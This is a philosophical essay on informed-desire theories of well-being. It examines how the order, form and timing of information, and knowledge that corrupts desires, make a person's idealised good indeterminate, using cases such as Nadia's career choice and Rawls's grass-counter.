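Even if a judge could take in everything about the lives open to a person, a theorist would still have to specify the order in which the judge receives the facts and whether they come as words, numbers, pictures or memories. She would also have to choose the age at which the person becomes fully informed. She could leave these choices open if they made no difference to what the informed self wanted. Otherwise, several wishes may have an equal claim to be what the person would want if fully informed, and the person's good may then be indeterminate.

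### The order of the facts

People's tastes and commitments often depend on what they come across first. A student who has lived for a long time with trainee doctors may see the first farm she visits only as a pleasant place for a weekend. If she had grown up next door to that farm, she might have thought of hospitals only as places to avoid.

An informed self's desires can depend on the order in which she learned the facts, even though she learns them all in the end. Early facts can change her desires before she learns the later ones, and the later facts may not change them back. In other cases the order makes no difference. Someone who learns that a glass contains petrol will refuse it, whether she hears first about the taste or about the damage it would do.

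In an invented case, Nadia is twenty-four and works in an insurance office. She could become a doctor (A), become a professional cellist (B), take over her aunt's farm (C) or stay in the office (D). She knows the office well, and her idealisation gives her complete knowledge of the other three lives, one at a time. The first life she learns about shapes her standard for judging the rest, and each later one impresses her a little less.

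| Order in which Nadia learns about the lives | Her final ranking |
|---|---|
| Medicine, music, farm | A > B > C > D |
| Music, farm, medicine | B > C > A > D |
| Farm, medicine, music | C > A > B > D |

The three informed Nadias know the same facts, and none of them has made a mistake in reasoning. They agree that the office is the worst of the four lives but disagree about which is best. Real people may be less impressionable than Nadia, but the theory needs an answer for anyone like her. The number of possible orders also grows quickly, from six for three bodies of information to more than 3.6 million for ten.

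The theorist could try to avoid the problem by presenting all the information at once. Brandt came close to this when he advised people to get the possible outcomes "as vividly (and equally) before the mind as possible", in a passage quoted in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*. He admitted that human minds are too limited to do this fully. A larger mind might manage it, but different ways of enlarging Nadia's mind could leave her with different desires. If the theorist skips the process and imagines a fully informed mind as similar as possible to Nadia's, several minds with different rankings might be equally similar to hers.

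### The form of the facts

Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, raises a problem for Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy that would remain even if the order of the information never mattered. Brandt thought that finding out what is good in his new sense of the word would still settle what to choose.

For example, a Harvard professor is deciding whether to accept a post in Los Angeles. Brandt recommends that he ask whether he would prefer the post after cognitive psychotherapy. The professor would already prefer it if not for a pride in Harvard's name that he picked up from his parents as a boy. If that pride would fade once he had pictured the facts vividly enough, he should take the job.

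The objection can be set out in steps:

1. Facts change what the professor wants only when he represents them to himself.
2. He can represent the same fact in many ways, for example in different words or in a picture.
3. Different representations of a fact can move him by different amounts, or in different directions.
4. So what he would want after representing the facts depends on how he represents them, as well as on what the facts are.
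5. No way of representing them is the neutral one.
6. Unless Brandt specifies a way, there may be no answer to what the professor would want after cognitive psychotherapy.

Suppose the new job means a forty-minute drive each way. If the professor works 225 days a year, he could also think of this as 300 hours a year in a car. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second may put him off much more. Similarly, thinking of his Harvard title as two words on a business card might help to cure him of his pride, while remembering his mother's face when he told her about the appointment might strengthen it.

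Brandt's requirement that the representation be ideally vivid does not determine which of these forms to use, since the business card and the mother's face can both be vivid. He also cannot choose the form that produces the best desires, because he would need to know which desires were best before applying his definition.

Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) make a similar point about language in their review of research on framing. A speaker always has to decide what to say, what to leave out and how to put it, so "every message must take one particular form and not another". They are writing about communication, but someone thinking silently about a job offer also has to think about it in some particular way.

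Brandt could answer that the professor should use every form, picturing both the card and his mother and thinking of the drive both as forty minutes and as 300 hours. This stops any one description from dominating by accident, but the professor must still decide how long to spend on each. Ten minutes on the card and an hour on his mother might leave him with different wishes from the reverse. Giving every form equal time would require him to decide how many forms there are, which is difficult because he has dozens of memories of his mother and only one business card.

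A more promising reply is that the right form of information is the one closest to living the life, as Sidgwick's "emotional" forecast and Mill's experienced judges both suggest. On this view, the professor should learn about the drive by imagining himself in the car, day after day, and the number of hours matters only because it helps him imagine this. This works for much of what makes up a life, but less well for risks. If he has one chance in ten of hating Los Angeles, a vivid image of being miserable there does not convey that probability, and making the image a tenth as vivid would be an odd way to represent it.

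### How much does vividness change people's minds?

The size of this problem depends partly on psychology. In an experiment retold in Wylie Communications' *Concrete writing style moves readers to act*, people heard arguments for and against a Mrs Johnson's fitness as a parent. Some heard the favourable arguments in vivid detail, and others heard the unfavourable ones in vivid detail. The details had almost no bearing on her fitness. One favourable detail was a Darth Vader toothbrush. One unfavourable argument was that she had not treated a scrape, and the vivid version added that the school nurse spilled red antiseptic on her uniform while cleaning it. Participants rated Mrs Johnson 5.8 out of 10 when the favourable arguments were vivid and 4.3 when the unfavourable ones were.

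This is a second-hand account from a marketing blog, and the participants were judging someone else rather than choosing a life. The toothbrush and the stain also add trivial facts, so the experiment does not completely isolate the effect of form. Still, a difference of 1.5 points is large for such minor details.

Kisielius and Sternthal (1986) report in *Examining the Vividness Controversy* that vividness often has no effect on people's judgements, and that it sometimes makes them more favourable and sometimes less. This helps Brandt somewhat, since many desires may be the same however vividly the person pictures the facts. But because the effect varies in direction, he can't correct for it with a simple rule, such as discounting whatever the person has pictured most clearly.

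No experiment has given people all the facts in every form and unlimited time to think, which is the test that would matter most. Brandt can therefore hope that the differences would disappear with enough repetition. But he needs them to disappear for desires about careers and marriages, where people have strong feelings and the facts are hard to summarise, and a study of trivial details cannot show that they would.

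### The moment of idealisation

Now suppose the theorist gives Nadia all the facts in a fixed order and form, but can do so when she is twenty-four, forty-five or seventy. At twenty-four she cares most about achievement, and full information leads her to prefer medicine. At seventy she cares more about having been close to a few people, and the same information leads her to prefer the farm.

As crazy88 explains Sobel's "too many voices" problem, a person's evaluative perspective changes over time, so her informed perspective will probably change too. She then has a series of informed selves, and some of them may give conflicting advice.

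The seventy-year-old's hindsight is no reason to trust her over the informed twenty-four-year-old, who also knows how things turned out because her information covers the whole of every life. The two differ in how much they care about achievement and closeness.

Sidgwick's answer, that a person's present desires count, makes sense for deciding what Nadia should do today but is less satisfactory as an account of her good on the whole. Medicine could be her best life when she goes to bed the night before a birthday, and the farm her best life when she wakes up, though neither life had changed. A theorist could accept this and say that medicine is best relative to Nadia at twenty-four and the farm relative to Nadia at seventy. But Nadia has only one life to lead, and the theory would no longer determine which is better for her as a whole.

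According to crazy88, the claim that the informed selves would agree is a substantive one that needs a substantive defence, and people may find it more plausible than they should. *Positive Illusions* (2005) reports two year-long studies of graduating students looking for full-time work. The students thought their preferences had stayed more consistent than their expressed preferences actually had. Those with this illusion also felt better during the search, were more satisfied with the outcome and received more job offers.

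These students were not fully informed, and some may have changed their minds because they learned something about the jobs. The studies therefore don't show that informed preferences change with age. But they give us a reason to be careful with the feeling that we have always wanted the same things, since people can have that feeling even when their preferences have changed.

The choice of moment matters even within a single day, because Nadia may want one thing when calm and another just after a concert. Harsanyi's demand for a suitable state of mind seems to favour what she wants when calm, but the concert may have let her feel what music would mean to her.

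### Could the selves disagree for good?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2021 that difficulties like these affect any view on which a person's idealised attitudes determine what is valuable for her. He was writing about everything a person has reason to care about, not only her own good, but most of his argument applies to her good too.

Carlsmith begins by imagining a robot whose programmers have written the goal of making paperclips into a particular place in its machinery. Someone could give this robot more knowledge and then check that the goal was still there. People instead have desires, habits and intuitions that often conflict, with no single place where their values are written down. The idealisation is supposed to turn these into a consistent set of values. So a theorist cannot pick out the right procedure by saying that it leaves Nadia's real values unchanged, because on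 this view her real values are whatever the right procedure produces.

He gives the example of a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. Before reading it, he may consider it a kind of brainwashing, but afterwards he would think it had shown him a better way to live. If full information includes knowing the novel from the inside, his informed self is an egoist. The theory needs a way to decide whether this counts as learning or as damage, and the altruist and the egoist will give different answers.

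Full information also fails to settle conflicts that a person already has. If Nadia wants both to help strangers and to stay near her family, knowing all the consequences will show her how much of each she can have, but not necessarily how much of one to give up for the other. Anyone who agrees with David Hume that facts alone do not tell us what to want should expect this.

Perhaps Nadia could choose the procedure herself. She might prefer to hear about each life from people who have led it, and to decide only after a month's rest. Carlsmith objects that people can be as divided about procedures as about everything else, and can make mistakes about them. Someone might choose a procedure that locked in his present prejudices before he had learned much. We could reply that he would not choose it if he were better informed, but then we would need to know how to inform him, which was the original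 question.

It is also not enough for the informed self to approve of the procedure that created it. The Nadia who learned about medicine first wants to be a doctor and may be glad she learned in that order, but the Nadia who started with the farm may be equally glad of hers. A brainwashed person could also approve of the brainwashing. Requiring small steps, each approved by the self that takes it, would rule out some of the worst procedures, but all three Nadias could have approved of every step and still reached different conclusions.

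Carlsmith does not claim to have shown that informed selves would never converge. Perhaps, after enough reflection, the order of Nadia's lessons would no longer affect her. But that is a hope about human psychology, and a theorist who relies on it should say what follows for Nadia's good if her informed selves don't converge.

### Counting only what they agree on

The most cautious answer is that one life is better for Nadia than another only if all her informed selves prefer it. A, B and C are then each better for her than the office, but the theory does not rank them against each other. Bernheim and Rangel's approach in economics is similarly cautious.

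A person's idealised selves may agree on enough to rule out some choices, even if they disagree about much else. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that many of his idealised selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible, so doing that would be a mistake for him. The same could be true of the poison and the doomed marriage that made the actual-desire theory look wrong.

But the theory then gives no verdict on the decision that worries Nadia. The agreement is also fragile, because adding another informed self can easily destroy it and can never create it. If one order in a million led Nadia to prefer the office, the theory could no longer rank the office worst.

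The theorist could lower the standard to a large majority, but the preferences of large majorities can form a cycle. In Nadia's case, two thirds of her informed selves prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If ten lives rotated in the same way, nine tenths of her informed selves would prefer each life to the next, and nine tenths would prefer the tenth to the first. With enough lives, any standard short of unanimity can produce a cycle.

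### Combining their rankings

If the selves disagree, they could vote. (crazy88's parliament of simulated selves is one version of this.) A simple majority vote gives the following results:

- A beats B by two votes to one, because only the music-first self prefers B.
- B beats C by two votes to one, because only the farm-first self prefers C.
- C beats A by two votes to one, because only the medicine-first self prefers A.
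- A, B and C each beat D by three votes to none.

Whichever of the first three lives Nadia picks, a majority of her informed selves would prefer another. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this kind of cycle among voters in the eighteenth century.

Scoring the lives with points avoids the cycle. Suppose each self gives three points to its favourite life, two to the next, one to the third and none to the last. A, B and C then get six points each and D gets none, so three lives tie for best, which seems reasonable. But if the aunt sells the farm, only three lives are left. Each self then gives two points, one point and none, and A beats B by five points to four. On this method, medicine and music were equally good for Nadia while the farm was available, and medicine became better when the farm was sold, though neither life had changed.

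The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that some trouble of this kind is unavoidable. With three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of rankings into one consistent and complete ranking while meeting three modest conditions: it respects unanimous preferences, compares two options only by how the voters rank those two, and does not let a single voter always decide. Majority voting can fail to give a consistent ranking, the points system lets the farm affect the comparison between medicine and music, and requiring unanimity leaves the ranking incomplete.

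Arrow's proof assumes that the selves supply only rankings, so the theorist might ask how strongly they want each life. Suppose the medicine-first self scores medicine, music and the farm at 10, 6 and 2, the music-first self scores them at 2, 10 and 5, and the farm-first self scores them at 8, 3 and 10. Medicine wins with a total of 20, against 19 for music and 17 for the farm. But if the music-first self feels everything twice as strongly as the others, we should double its scores. Music then wins with 29, and the other two have 22 each.

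It is hard to say what would show that ten points on one self's scale are worth twenty on another's. Philosophers face the same problem when they try to compare the welfare of different people. Rosati notes that Allan Gibbard defends the older view, also held by Sidgwick, that the problem arises within a single life too.

The theorist also has to decide which selves get a vote. Nadia could also learn about the lives in three other orders. If she always ranks the lives in the order in which she learns about them, adding the selves from these orders replaces the cycle with a tie in which each of A, B and C gets half the votes against each of the others. Even a clear winner might mean little to Nadia, since one self could vote for the farm because it loves solitude and another because it loves her aunt's company. If Nadia asked why the farm was better for her, the theorist could only tell her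 the result of the count.

### Privileging one self

A theorist could instead say that only one informed self counts. This gives a complete ranking with no cycles, as long as the chosen self has one. But the choice is hard to justify. crazy88 thinks picking the self at one particular time would be ad hoc, and the same seems true of picking one order.

The best candidate is probably the informed self that keeps the most of what the actual person cares about. If Nadia already plays the cello at weekends, the music-first self may keep more of her present concerns than the other two, and she may find its advice easier to accept. This fits the view that a person's good must engage her.

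But the theorist would have to say how to measure closeness, since one self might keep more of Nadia's desires while another keeps the stronger ones. Her present concerns may also depend partly on the order in which she happened to encounter things. If she took up the cello only because a neighbour was selling one cheaply, then favouring the self closest to her makes her good depend on that chance event. And since the theorist idealises people because their present desires may rest on ignorance, it is not clear why closeness to those desires should decide between fully informed selves.

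### Accepting that the lives are incomparable

A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* doubts that the theory should always give an answer. A definition of baldness is worse if it draws a sharp line between two heads with almost the same amount of hair. Similarly, if a person's informed selves disagree about which of two lives to recommend, it may be reasonable to conclude that the lives really are incomparable.

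Incomparable lives are not equally good. If medicine and the farm were equally good for Nadia, a slightly better-paid medical post would be better for her than the farm. Yet the farm-first self might still prefer the farm to the better-paid post, and the medicine-first self would prefer either post to the farm. So the farm is incomparable with both posts, even though one post is clearly better than the other.

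Nadia could therefore leave the better-paid post for the farm, and later leave the farm for the worse-paid post, without choosing anything worse either time. She would then have a job that all her informed selves agree is worse than the one she started with. She can avoid this by remembering her earlier choices, but the theory's comparisons between lives do not require her to.

Accepting incomparability also gives up part of what made the theory attractive. As Rosati describes them, full-information theories were supposed to rank even lives that seemed incommensurable, while allowing several to tie for best. If they cannot rank medicine, music and the farm, they help Nadia little more than her own unaided judgement does. Objective theories may have the same kind of gap, since friendship and achievement are also hard to compare, so this is not a reason to prefer them.

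### Letting the actual self choose

Carlsmith leans towards a different response, in which people treat their idealised selves as advisers and decide for themselves which to trust. On this view, Nadia partly creates the answer to which of her informed selves is right by choosing, rather than discovering it.

We could turn this into a theory of Nadia's good by imagining that she meets all three of her informed selves, hears what each wants for her and why, and chooses one as her trustee. Her good is then whatever that self wants for her. People already do something similar when they pick a role model, or when they turn down a promotion because they don't want to become the kind of person who would enjoy it.

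This gives the final choice to the person who knows least, so it seems to abandon Loeb's epistemological intuition that knowledge improves our motivations. However, Nadia's ignorance can do only limited harm, because she chooses only between the wishes of fully informed selves. She can't choose a self that wants her to drink petrol because it thinks the glass holds gin.

It is harder to say how Nadia's choice affects which life is better for her. If medicine becomes better for her because she chooses the medicine-first self, then the farm would have become better if she had chosen differently, so neither choice could have been wrong. Some people will find this liberating, but others will feel that when Nadia lies awake wondering which life would be best for her, she could get the answer wrong.

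She also may not choose the same trustee every time. She has to meet the three selves in some order, hear their advice in some form and decide on a particular day. If she is as impressionable as before, she will choose whichever self speaks to her first.

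## Handling knowledge that corrupts or destroys desires

Even if every informed version of a person wanted the same thing, whatever the order, form or date of the information, a theorist would still have to ask whether the information had improved her desires or only changed them. Sometimes it clearly improves them. In an example from Shemmer, someone stops wanting a very strong drug once he learns its long-term effects.

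But people can also lose a desire that seems worth having, or gain one that does not, by learning something true. Allan Gibbard raised cases of this kind against Brandt in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990). An official, for example, may stay honest only because he never dwells on what a bribe would buy. He knows it would pay for a boat, and if he pictured the boat vividly and often enough, as Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy requires, he would stop minding the bribe. In *Ethics, Fitting Attitudes, and Practical Reason* (2009), Nye draws on Gibbard's examples to argue that the fact that the official would stop minding is not a good enough reason for him to give up his honesty now.

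### What the ideal-advisor formula can handle

On Railton's formula, a person's good is what their fully informed self would want their actual self to want or pursue. This helps when the knowledge damages only the informed self's own enjoyment.

Suppose a man likes eating with his friends, but his fully informed self vividly pictures what is going on in everyone's stomach and no longer wants to eat. The bare formula implies that dinner is not good for the man, because he would not want it if he were fully informed. But his informed self also knows that the actual man will be thinking about the food and the conversation. It can refuse dinner for itself and still want him to go, much as someone with a stomach bug can be glad that her family is enjoying lunch. A formula based on what the informed self wants for the actual man fails here only if the informed self is too disgusted to bear the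 thought of anyone eating.

Some goods depend on ignorance. Suppose a woman's friends have planned a surprise party for her. Her informed self knows about the party and can't be surprised, but it can still want the actual woman to walk in suspecting nothing. Railton's formula gives the right answer here. The case is awkward for Rosati's version of the resonance requirement, which says that the informed self's wish has to matter to the woman when she learns of it, because she can't learn of this wish without spoiling the party. A theorist could let her learn of it afterwards or tell her only that she will enjoy Saturday evening, and either seems good enough.

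The formula does not help with the official. His informed self wants the boat, and the actual official would get just as much use out of it. A defender could accept that an undiscovered bribe would be good for the official, though wrong. This reply is fair, since Gibbard's target was an account of which desires are rational, and a theory of welfare can more easily allow that people benefit from wrongdoing. The case is a problem for a theory of welfare only if the official wants an honest life for himself and does not merely think he has a duty to lead one. Such an official thinks his life would be worse if he were corrupt, even with a boat. After enough vivid pictures of the boat, he would no longer think so, and the theory would imply that he had been wrong about his own good.

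Knowledge can also depress people. Full information includes the suffering of everyone alive. Suppose a woman loves gardening, but her informed self vividly appreciates every famine and every torture cell, and so stops wanting anything. It then has no wishes for her, so the theory implies that nothing is good for her, including the garden. It might even want her to die, since, as Nye notes, a person's desire not to kill herself might not survive some facts. This differs from the worry that an informed self would look down on an ordinary life because it had known better ones. The gardener's informed self has lost the ability to take an interest in any life. Railton could reply that the informed self should consider what it would want in the gardener's place, where it would not be depressed. But people in a deep depression often can't see the point of things even for those who are well.

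Finally, some knowledge creates a craving. To know what using heroin is like, a woman's informed self must know the craving as well as the high, and the craving may remain. (On the amnesia model, it might return along with the judge's memories.) Her informed self also knows that she would lose her job and her friends if she took the drug. If it hates being addicted, it will want her never to start, and the formula gives the right answer. But it might instead want heroin more than work or friendship, and want her to choose heroin too, without being mistaken about the facts or about how to get what it wants.

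In the cases of the official, the gardener and the willing addict, the information changes what the informed self wants *for* the actual person. Asking the informed self for advice cannot undo this, so the theorist has to explain what is wrong with the change itself.

### Reasons and mere causes

The natural diagnosis is that the information changes what the person wants without giving her a reason for the change. If a thirsty woman learns that her glass contains petrol, she has a reason to put it down. A blow to the head might also make her put it down, but it wouldn't give her a reason to. The official's vivid picture of the boat is accurate, but its effect on his honesty seems more like the effect of the blow than the effect of the news about the petrol.

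It can be hard to tell which kind of change has taken place. Nye discusses the philosopher Stephen Darwall's example of Roberta, who has had a sheltered upbringing. At university she sees a film about the hardships of textile workers in the southern United States, and afterwards she spends time each week helping with a boycott on their behalf. Darwall thinks that appreciating the workers' situation gave her a new desire to relieve their suffering, and that she was responding to reasons. Nye is less sure, because *Birth of a Nation* and *Triumph of the Will* probably gave their audiences new desires too, and we hesitate to call that reasoning. He suggests that vivid images can work like conditioning, only faster, much as a single bout of nausea can put people off a food.

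A full-information theorist can answer that propaganda misleads people, whereas her theory uses only truths. But propaganda can also consist only of truths, such as a film made entirely from accurate footage of one ethnic group's crimes. Full information would add the crimes of other groups, which might correct the viewer's impression or might make the viewer hate those groups too.

Nye's main argument uses Brandt's example of Albert, who dislikes being near rabbits because somebody made a loud noise as he was reaching out to one. By repeatedly and vividly attending to the fact that rabbits do not cause loud noises, Albert could lose the aversion. Applied to Albert and the official, the argument runs as follows:

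1. Vivid attention to the facts would remove Albert's aversion to rabbits and the official's aversion to taking bribes.
2. In both cases, the facts are true and the procedure is the same.
3. We think that Albert has responded to a reason and that the official has not.
4. So the procedure does not explain why we treat them differently.
5. The explanation is that we already thought the fact about rabbits counted against Albert's aversion, and did not think that the boat counted against the official's.

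If this is right, losing a desire under full information cannot be what makes the desire irrational, because we can't interpret the loss until we know which facts count against which desires. Surviving full information doesn't show that a desire is rational either, since some phobias may be too deeply ingrained for any fact to remove.

The full-information theorist could try to explain the difference by what each man already wants. Nye considers something like this for Roberta. She may always have wanted to help people in a certain kind of situation, though she could not have put it into words, and the film showed her that the textile workers were in it. On this view, a fact gives a person a reason when it shows that something would satisfy or frustrate a desire she already has. The boat gives the official some reason to take the bribe, because he likes boats. But it gives him no reason to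 stop caring about honesty, so he should weigh his liking for boats against his concern for honesty at their present strengths, and the concern for honesty is presumably stronger.

This version does not require the theorist to say which desires are good, but it is very restrictive. If Albert's aversion is intrinsic, he would avoid rabbits even if he expected no noise, so the fact that rabbits are quiet does not show that avoiding them frustrates anything he wants. Unless he has some other reason to lose the aversion, such as a wish to keep pets, the theory gives no grounds for removing it. It also could not count a desire that a person would acquire only through a new experience, such as the desire a woman would have for her child's company once the child was born.

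Nye thinks that people can also reason about what to want for its own sake. One woman already hates contributing to animals' suffering, and she stops eating eggs and dairy products when she learns how farms treat animals. Another already knows this but has never cared. She comes to care after thinking about how people ought to treat space aliens with minds like ours, and whether an animal's species should matter apart from its psychology. She learns nothing new about farms, yet she seems to be responding to reasons. A full-information theorist could count this as part of reasoning without error, but would then need a standard for good reasoning about ends, which the bare formula does not contain.

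### Piper's objection to Brandt

Piper argues in *Brandt's Instrumentalism* that Brandt confuses conditioning with deliberation. She gives two examples of desires that his procedure, cognitive psychotherapy, would remove by weakening the associations behind them. One person came to associate condensed milk with being cared for as a baby, and as an adult he craves it overwhelmingly and neglects friendship and other sources of emotional support. Another learned as a child to connect play with his parents' disapproval, and has grown up joyless and averse to relaxation and humour.

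Both men would probably be better off. But almost every learned desire comes from some association, so Piper thinks almost every one could fail the test. Brandt saw this danger, and in a passage Piper quotes, he lists some desires that such a test might condemn, including "A liking for Christmas carols, affection for one's mother" and even the desire for one's own happiness. He condemns only desires that the procedure would actually weaken, so affection for one's mother is safe if it is strong enough to survive.

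This protects the affection for the wrong reason. Suppose a daughter spent months reminding herself that her elderly mother is very different from the young woman who used to feed her, and her affection faded. We would not conclude that loving her mother had been a mistake.

Brandt could do better by distinguishing between the examples. According to Piper, Brandt would say that the man who avoids play falsely assumes that play generally leads to punishment. If the man does expect punishment, the facts correct his error, and repetition only helps him absorb the correction. Many people who know that flying is safe need several uneventful flights before they stop being afraid. But a woman who loves carols because of her childhood Christmases need not believe anything false about carols. Brandt could say that a desire is irrational only if it both would fade and depended on a false expectation.

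This would preserve the desires in the carols and mother examples. But it would give up much of Brandt's ambition, since he wanted to criticise intrinsic desires, including those that involve no expectation. On the revised test, disliking a colleague because he has the same accent as a bad teacher would be as acceptable as loving carols.

### Testing the repairs

A theorist could add a condition that excludes harmful effects from the idealisation, rather than use a general distinction between reasons and causes. But if she chooses the condition by looking at which desires it would remove, critics can object that her theory relies on objective values.

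A repair is neutral if someone could state it and see its point without knowing which desires it would remove. An analogy from Sobel suggests this test. To find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best, testers might cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that the taste of toothpaste does not always spoil the same flavour. They might also run the test double-blind. None of these rules depends on which flavour wins.

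Harsanyi and Arneson require a calm state of mind. This helps with the diner, whose nausea will pass, and may help with the gardener, if her horror gives way to something steadier. It doesn't help with the official, who can calmly plan how to spend a bribe, or with a heroin user, who may be at her calmest just after a dose. The theorist could define calm neutrally, say by pulse and breathing. But requiring calm in this sense would also exclude some of the feelings that a vivid grasp of the facts ought to produce, and that Sidgwick's champagne drinker lacked. If the theorist excludes only the emotions that distort desires, she needs to say what undistorted desires would be like, and the condition is no longer neutral.

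Another repair is to admit only relevant facts, which requires a definition of relevance. As Velleman describes Brandt's procedure, the person considers all available information that would have a specific effect on her desires, meaning an effect on particular ones. This test is neutral because it refers only to causes and effects. It may exclude the knowledge that depresses the gardener, if that knowledge dulls all her desires alike. But the thought of the boat would corrupt the official by weakening a particular desire, his aversion to bribes, so it counts as relevant on Brandt's definition.

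Sobel's own account of why information matters suggests a better definition. He thinks the informed self is given information and experience so that it knows what an option would really be like. Dinner with friends is not much like looking into their stomachs, and an afternoon in the garden is not like an afternoon in a famine. Someone who could think only of stomachs or famine would have a less accurate idea of the dinner or the garden. The theorist can therefore exclude these thoughts, or at least limit the attention they get, without deciding whether dining and gardening are worth wanting.

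The phrase "what an option would really be like" is hard to interpret. If it covers only how the option would feel, it leaves out facts that matter to people, such as whether a husband who seems loving is faithful. If it covers everything true of the option, it includes digestion again, since eating dinner involves digesting it. Neither interpretation helps with the official or the addict, because the pleasures of the boat and the drug are part of what those options are like.

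The theorist could also exclude changes that work by shock or addiction, much as Brandt already rules out artificially induced states and the influence of rewards and punishments. But she can't exclude all conditioning, because his procedure relies on it, or every change that involves the brain, because all learning does. She might exclude desires that arise suddenly, that the person can't resist and that persist even when she has to give up a great deal for them. That would rule out a craving for heroin, but also many parents' love for a newborn baby. If the theorist makes an exception for the parents because their love is valuable, she is no longer neutral about which desires are worth having.

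A more principled rule would exclude any desire that persists whether or not the person enjoys the thing when she gets it, as when an addict goes on craving a drug he no longer enjoys. Such a desire is a poor guide to what getting the thing would be like, so someone could see the point of the rule without knowing that it applied to heroin. But the rule would permit a craving for heroin in a user who still enjoyed it. It would also exclude some desires that were never about enjoyment, such as a dying man's wish to finish a book he hates writing. It does not affect the official, since he is neither shocked nor addicted and would enjoy his boat.

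The remaining repair is to judge new desires by the person's present values, as Sidgwick did when he asked what a man would *now* desire. The informed self learns that heroin users crave heroin but does not take on the craving. It judges a life on heroin by what the actual woman cares about. If she wants her friends and her work, and does not want a drug to control her life, heroin is bad for her. The same method preserves the official's honesty and the gardener's love of her garden. It is also neutral, because it selects desires by when the person has them, not by their merit.

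The drawback is that it protects whatever the person happens to value now. Piper describes a twenty-year-old who knows that at sixty he will be terrified of dying from lung cancer, but sixty is too far away to worry him much. Judged by his present values, that terror may count for very little, and starting to smoke could be good for him. The present desires of someone already addicted include the craving, and the man in Shemmer's example who hates gay people keeps his hatred.

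The theorist can reduce this problem by asking which *changes* in desire a person would now welcome. The official presumably avoids thinking about bribes because he expects to be tempted and does not want to be. The twenty-year-old might be glad to care more about his old age, even though he cares little now. Many addicts would be glad to lose their craving, and people who take music courses hope to acquire a new taste. This version lets knowledge change what a person wants but excludes some of the changes that look most like corruption, without requiring the theorist to say which desires are good.

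However, people's opinions about how they would like to change may rest on ignorance. A woman might refuse to learn about a religion because she had heard only lies about it. The theorist could correct the lies first, but she can't give the woman complete and vivid knowledge before asking, because that knowledge might change the woman before she can object. The theorist would have to rely on a plain description of each change. That is probably enough for heroin, since few people would agree to a change after hearing that it would make them care more about a drug than about their friends. It is less helpful for an official who has never asked himself whether he wants to stay honest. He has no present opinion for the theorist to consult, and if he pictures the boat to help him form one, he may no longer mind being corrupt.

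## Checking that the theory still rests on desire

To deal with the corrupt official, the addict and the depressed gardener, a theorist may have added several conditions to the bare formula. Critics suspect that these conditions, rather than desire, determine the theory's results. If she keeps adjusting the idealisation until it gives the answers she expects, the results depend on her own views about which lives are good. Sobel (2017), in *How to be a Subjectivist*, traces the underlying question to Plato's *Euthyphro*: are things valuable because people value them, or do people rightly value them because they are already valuable? A full-information theorist has to give the first answer about a person's good. According to the collapse objection, idealising people's desires commits her to the second.

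### Is an objective list behind the repairs?

One form of the objection is that theorists choose their conditions by relying on a view about which desires are good. A theorist who excludes irresistible cravings but makes an exception for parents' love of their babies has relied on such a view. After a few more changes like this, her theory counts love, friendship and knowledge as good for people and leaves out heroin and bribes. An objectivist could have given the same list without appealing to an informed self.

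James Griffin raised a related worry about informed desire in *Well-Being* (1986). When people understand what they want, features of the thing explain why they want it, so the theory could seemingly be based on those features and leave out the desire. Griffin did not conclude that desire was irrelevant, because he thought that wanting something and understanding what makes it worth having were too closely connected for either to come first. Richard Arneson, who had defended informed preferences as a measure of welfare in the 1980s, went further and later argued for an objective-list theory.

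In matters of taste, a desire theorist can answer Griffin's question. Suppose a woman finds Dave Chappelle funnier than Chris Rock. She is responding to features of their acts, such as the timing and the choice of subjects. But the same features may not amuse her brother, so to judge which show would be better for her, we need to know how she responds to the acts as well as what they are like. An objectivist can accept this by putting enjoyment on his list of goods.

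The complaint about adjusting the theory succeeds only if the desire theorist makes her own judgement about what is good part of the theory. She can use her judgement about the man with the cherry allergy as a reason to abandon the actual-desire theory, just as hedonists and objectivists test their theories against cases. Telling the man about his allergy requires no view about which desires are good, but removing his desires for worthless things requires one.

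### If informed people agree, and if they don't

The other form of the objection is a dilemma about what informed people would want:

1. Either fully informed people would want much the same things for themselves, or they would not.
2. If they would, the best explanation is that they have all recognised what is good, as witnesses who agree that a car was red have all seen its colour.
3. If they would not, the theory has to accept whatever each of them wants, however pointless it is.
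4. So either informed desires detect goods that do not depend on them, or they are a poor guide to anyone's good.

The second premise is weak. Agreement among witnesses is good evidence when they have nothing in common except having seen the car. But people have similar bodies and a shared evolutionary history, which would explain why nearly all of them want company and hate being thirsty. They could agree on this even if nothing were good independently of what anyone wanted.

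Agreement among all possible reasoners, however strange their psychology, would be harder to explain this way. Some Kantian philosophers expect such agreement about morality because they think immoral people make a mistake in reasoning. Sobel doubts this, since immorality seems mean and selfish but not necessarily self-contradictory. He adds that it would be just as surprising if everyone who made something ugly had to be incoherent. Even if the Kantians were right, the agreement would come from the nature of reasoning, so it would not prove that the reasoners had discovered independent goods.

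### The contented grass-counter

The third premise relies on cases like Rawls's grass-counter, a man who earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems and whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. Rawls says we would naturally look for another explanation, such as a neurosis that made the man averse to human company early in life. But if it is in his nature to enjoy this and nothing else, and nobody can change him, Rawls accepts that a rational plan for him will centre on counting grass, which makes it good for him on Rawls's theory.

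Sharon Street calls people like this "ideally coherent eccentrics". They make no factual or logical mistake, so the full-information theorist has nothing to correct.

A defender can accept Rawls's verdict and try to make it seem less strange. Sobel thinks people rarely keep all the details of the case in mind. They imagine someone who would find friends and more meaningful work rewarding if he tried them, and the theory already implies that he would be better off with a different life. The difficult case is a man who vividly and accurately understands every alternative, still prefers counting grass and never regrets it. It is less clear that sending him back to what Sobel calls "the cocktail party" would do him any good.

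Sobel also suggests our intuitions come from experience with ordinary people. Almost everyone gets something from friendship, so we seldom have to think seriously about someone who gets nothing from it. This could explain why the verdict seems odd even if it is correct, although an objectivist will say it seems odd because it is false. We may also be confusing what is good for the man with what is useful to others or admirable. He wastes a mathematical talent that could help others, and few people would admire how he spends his days, but neither fact shows that his life is bad for him.

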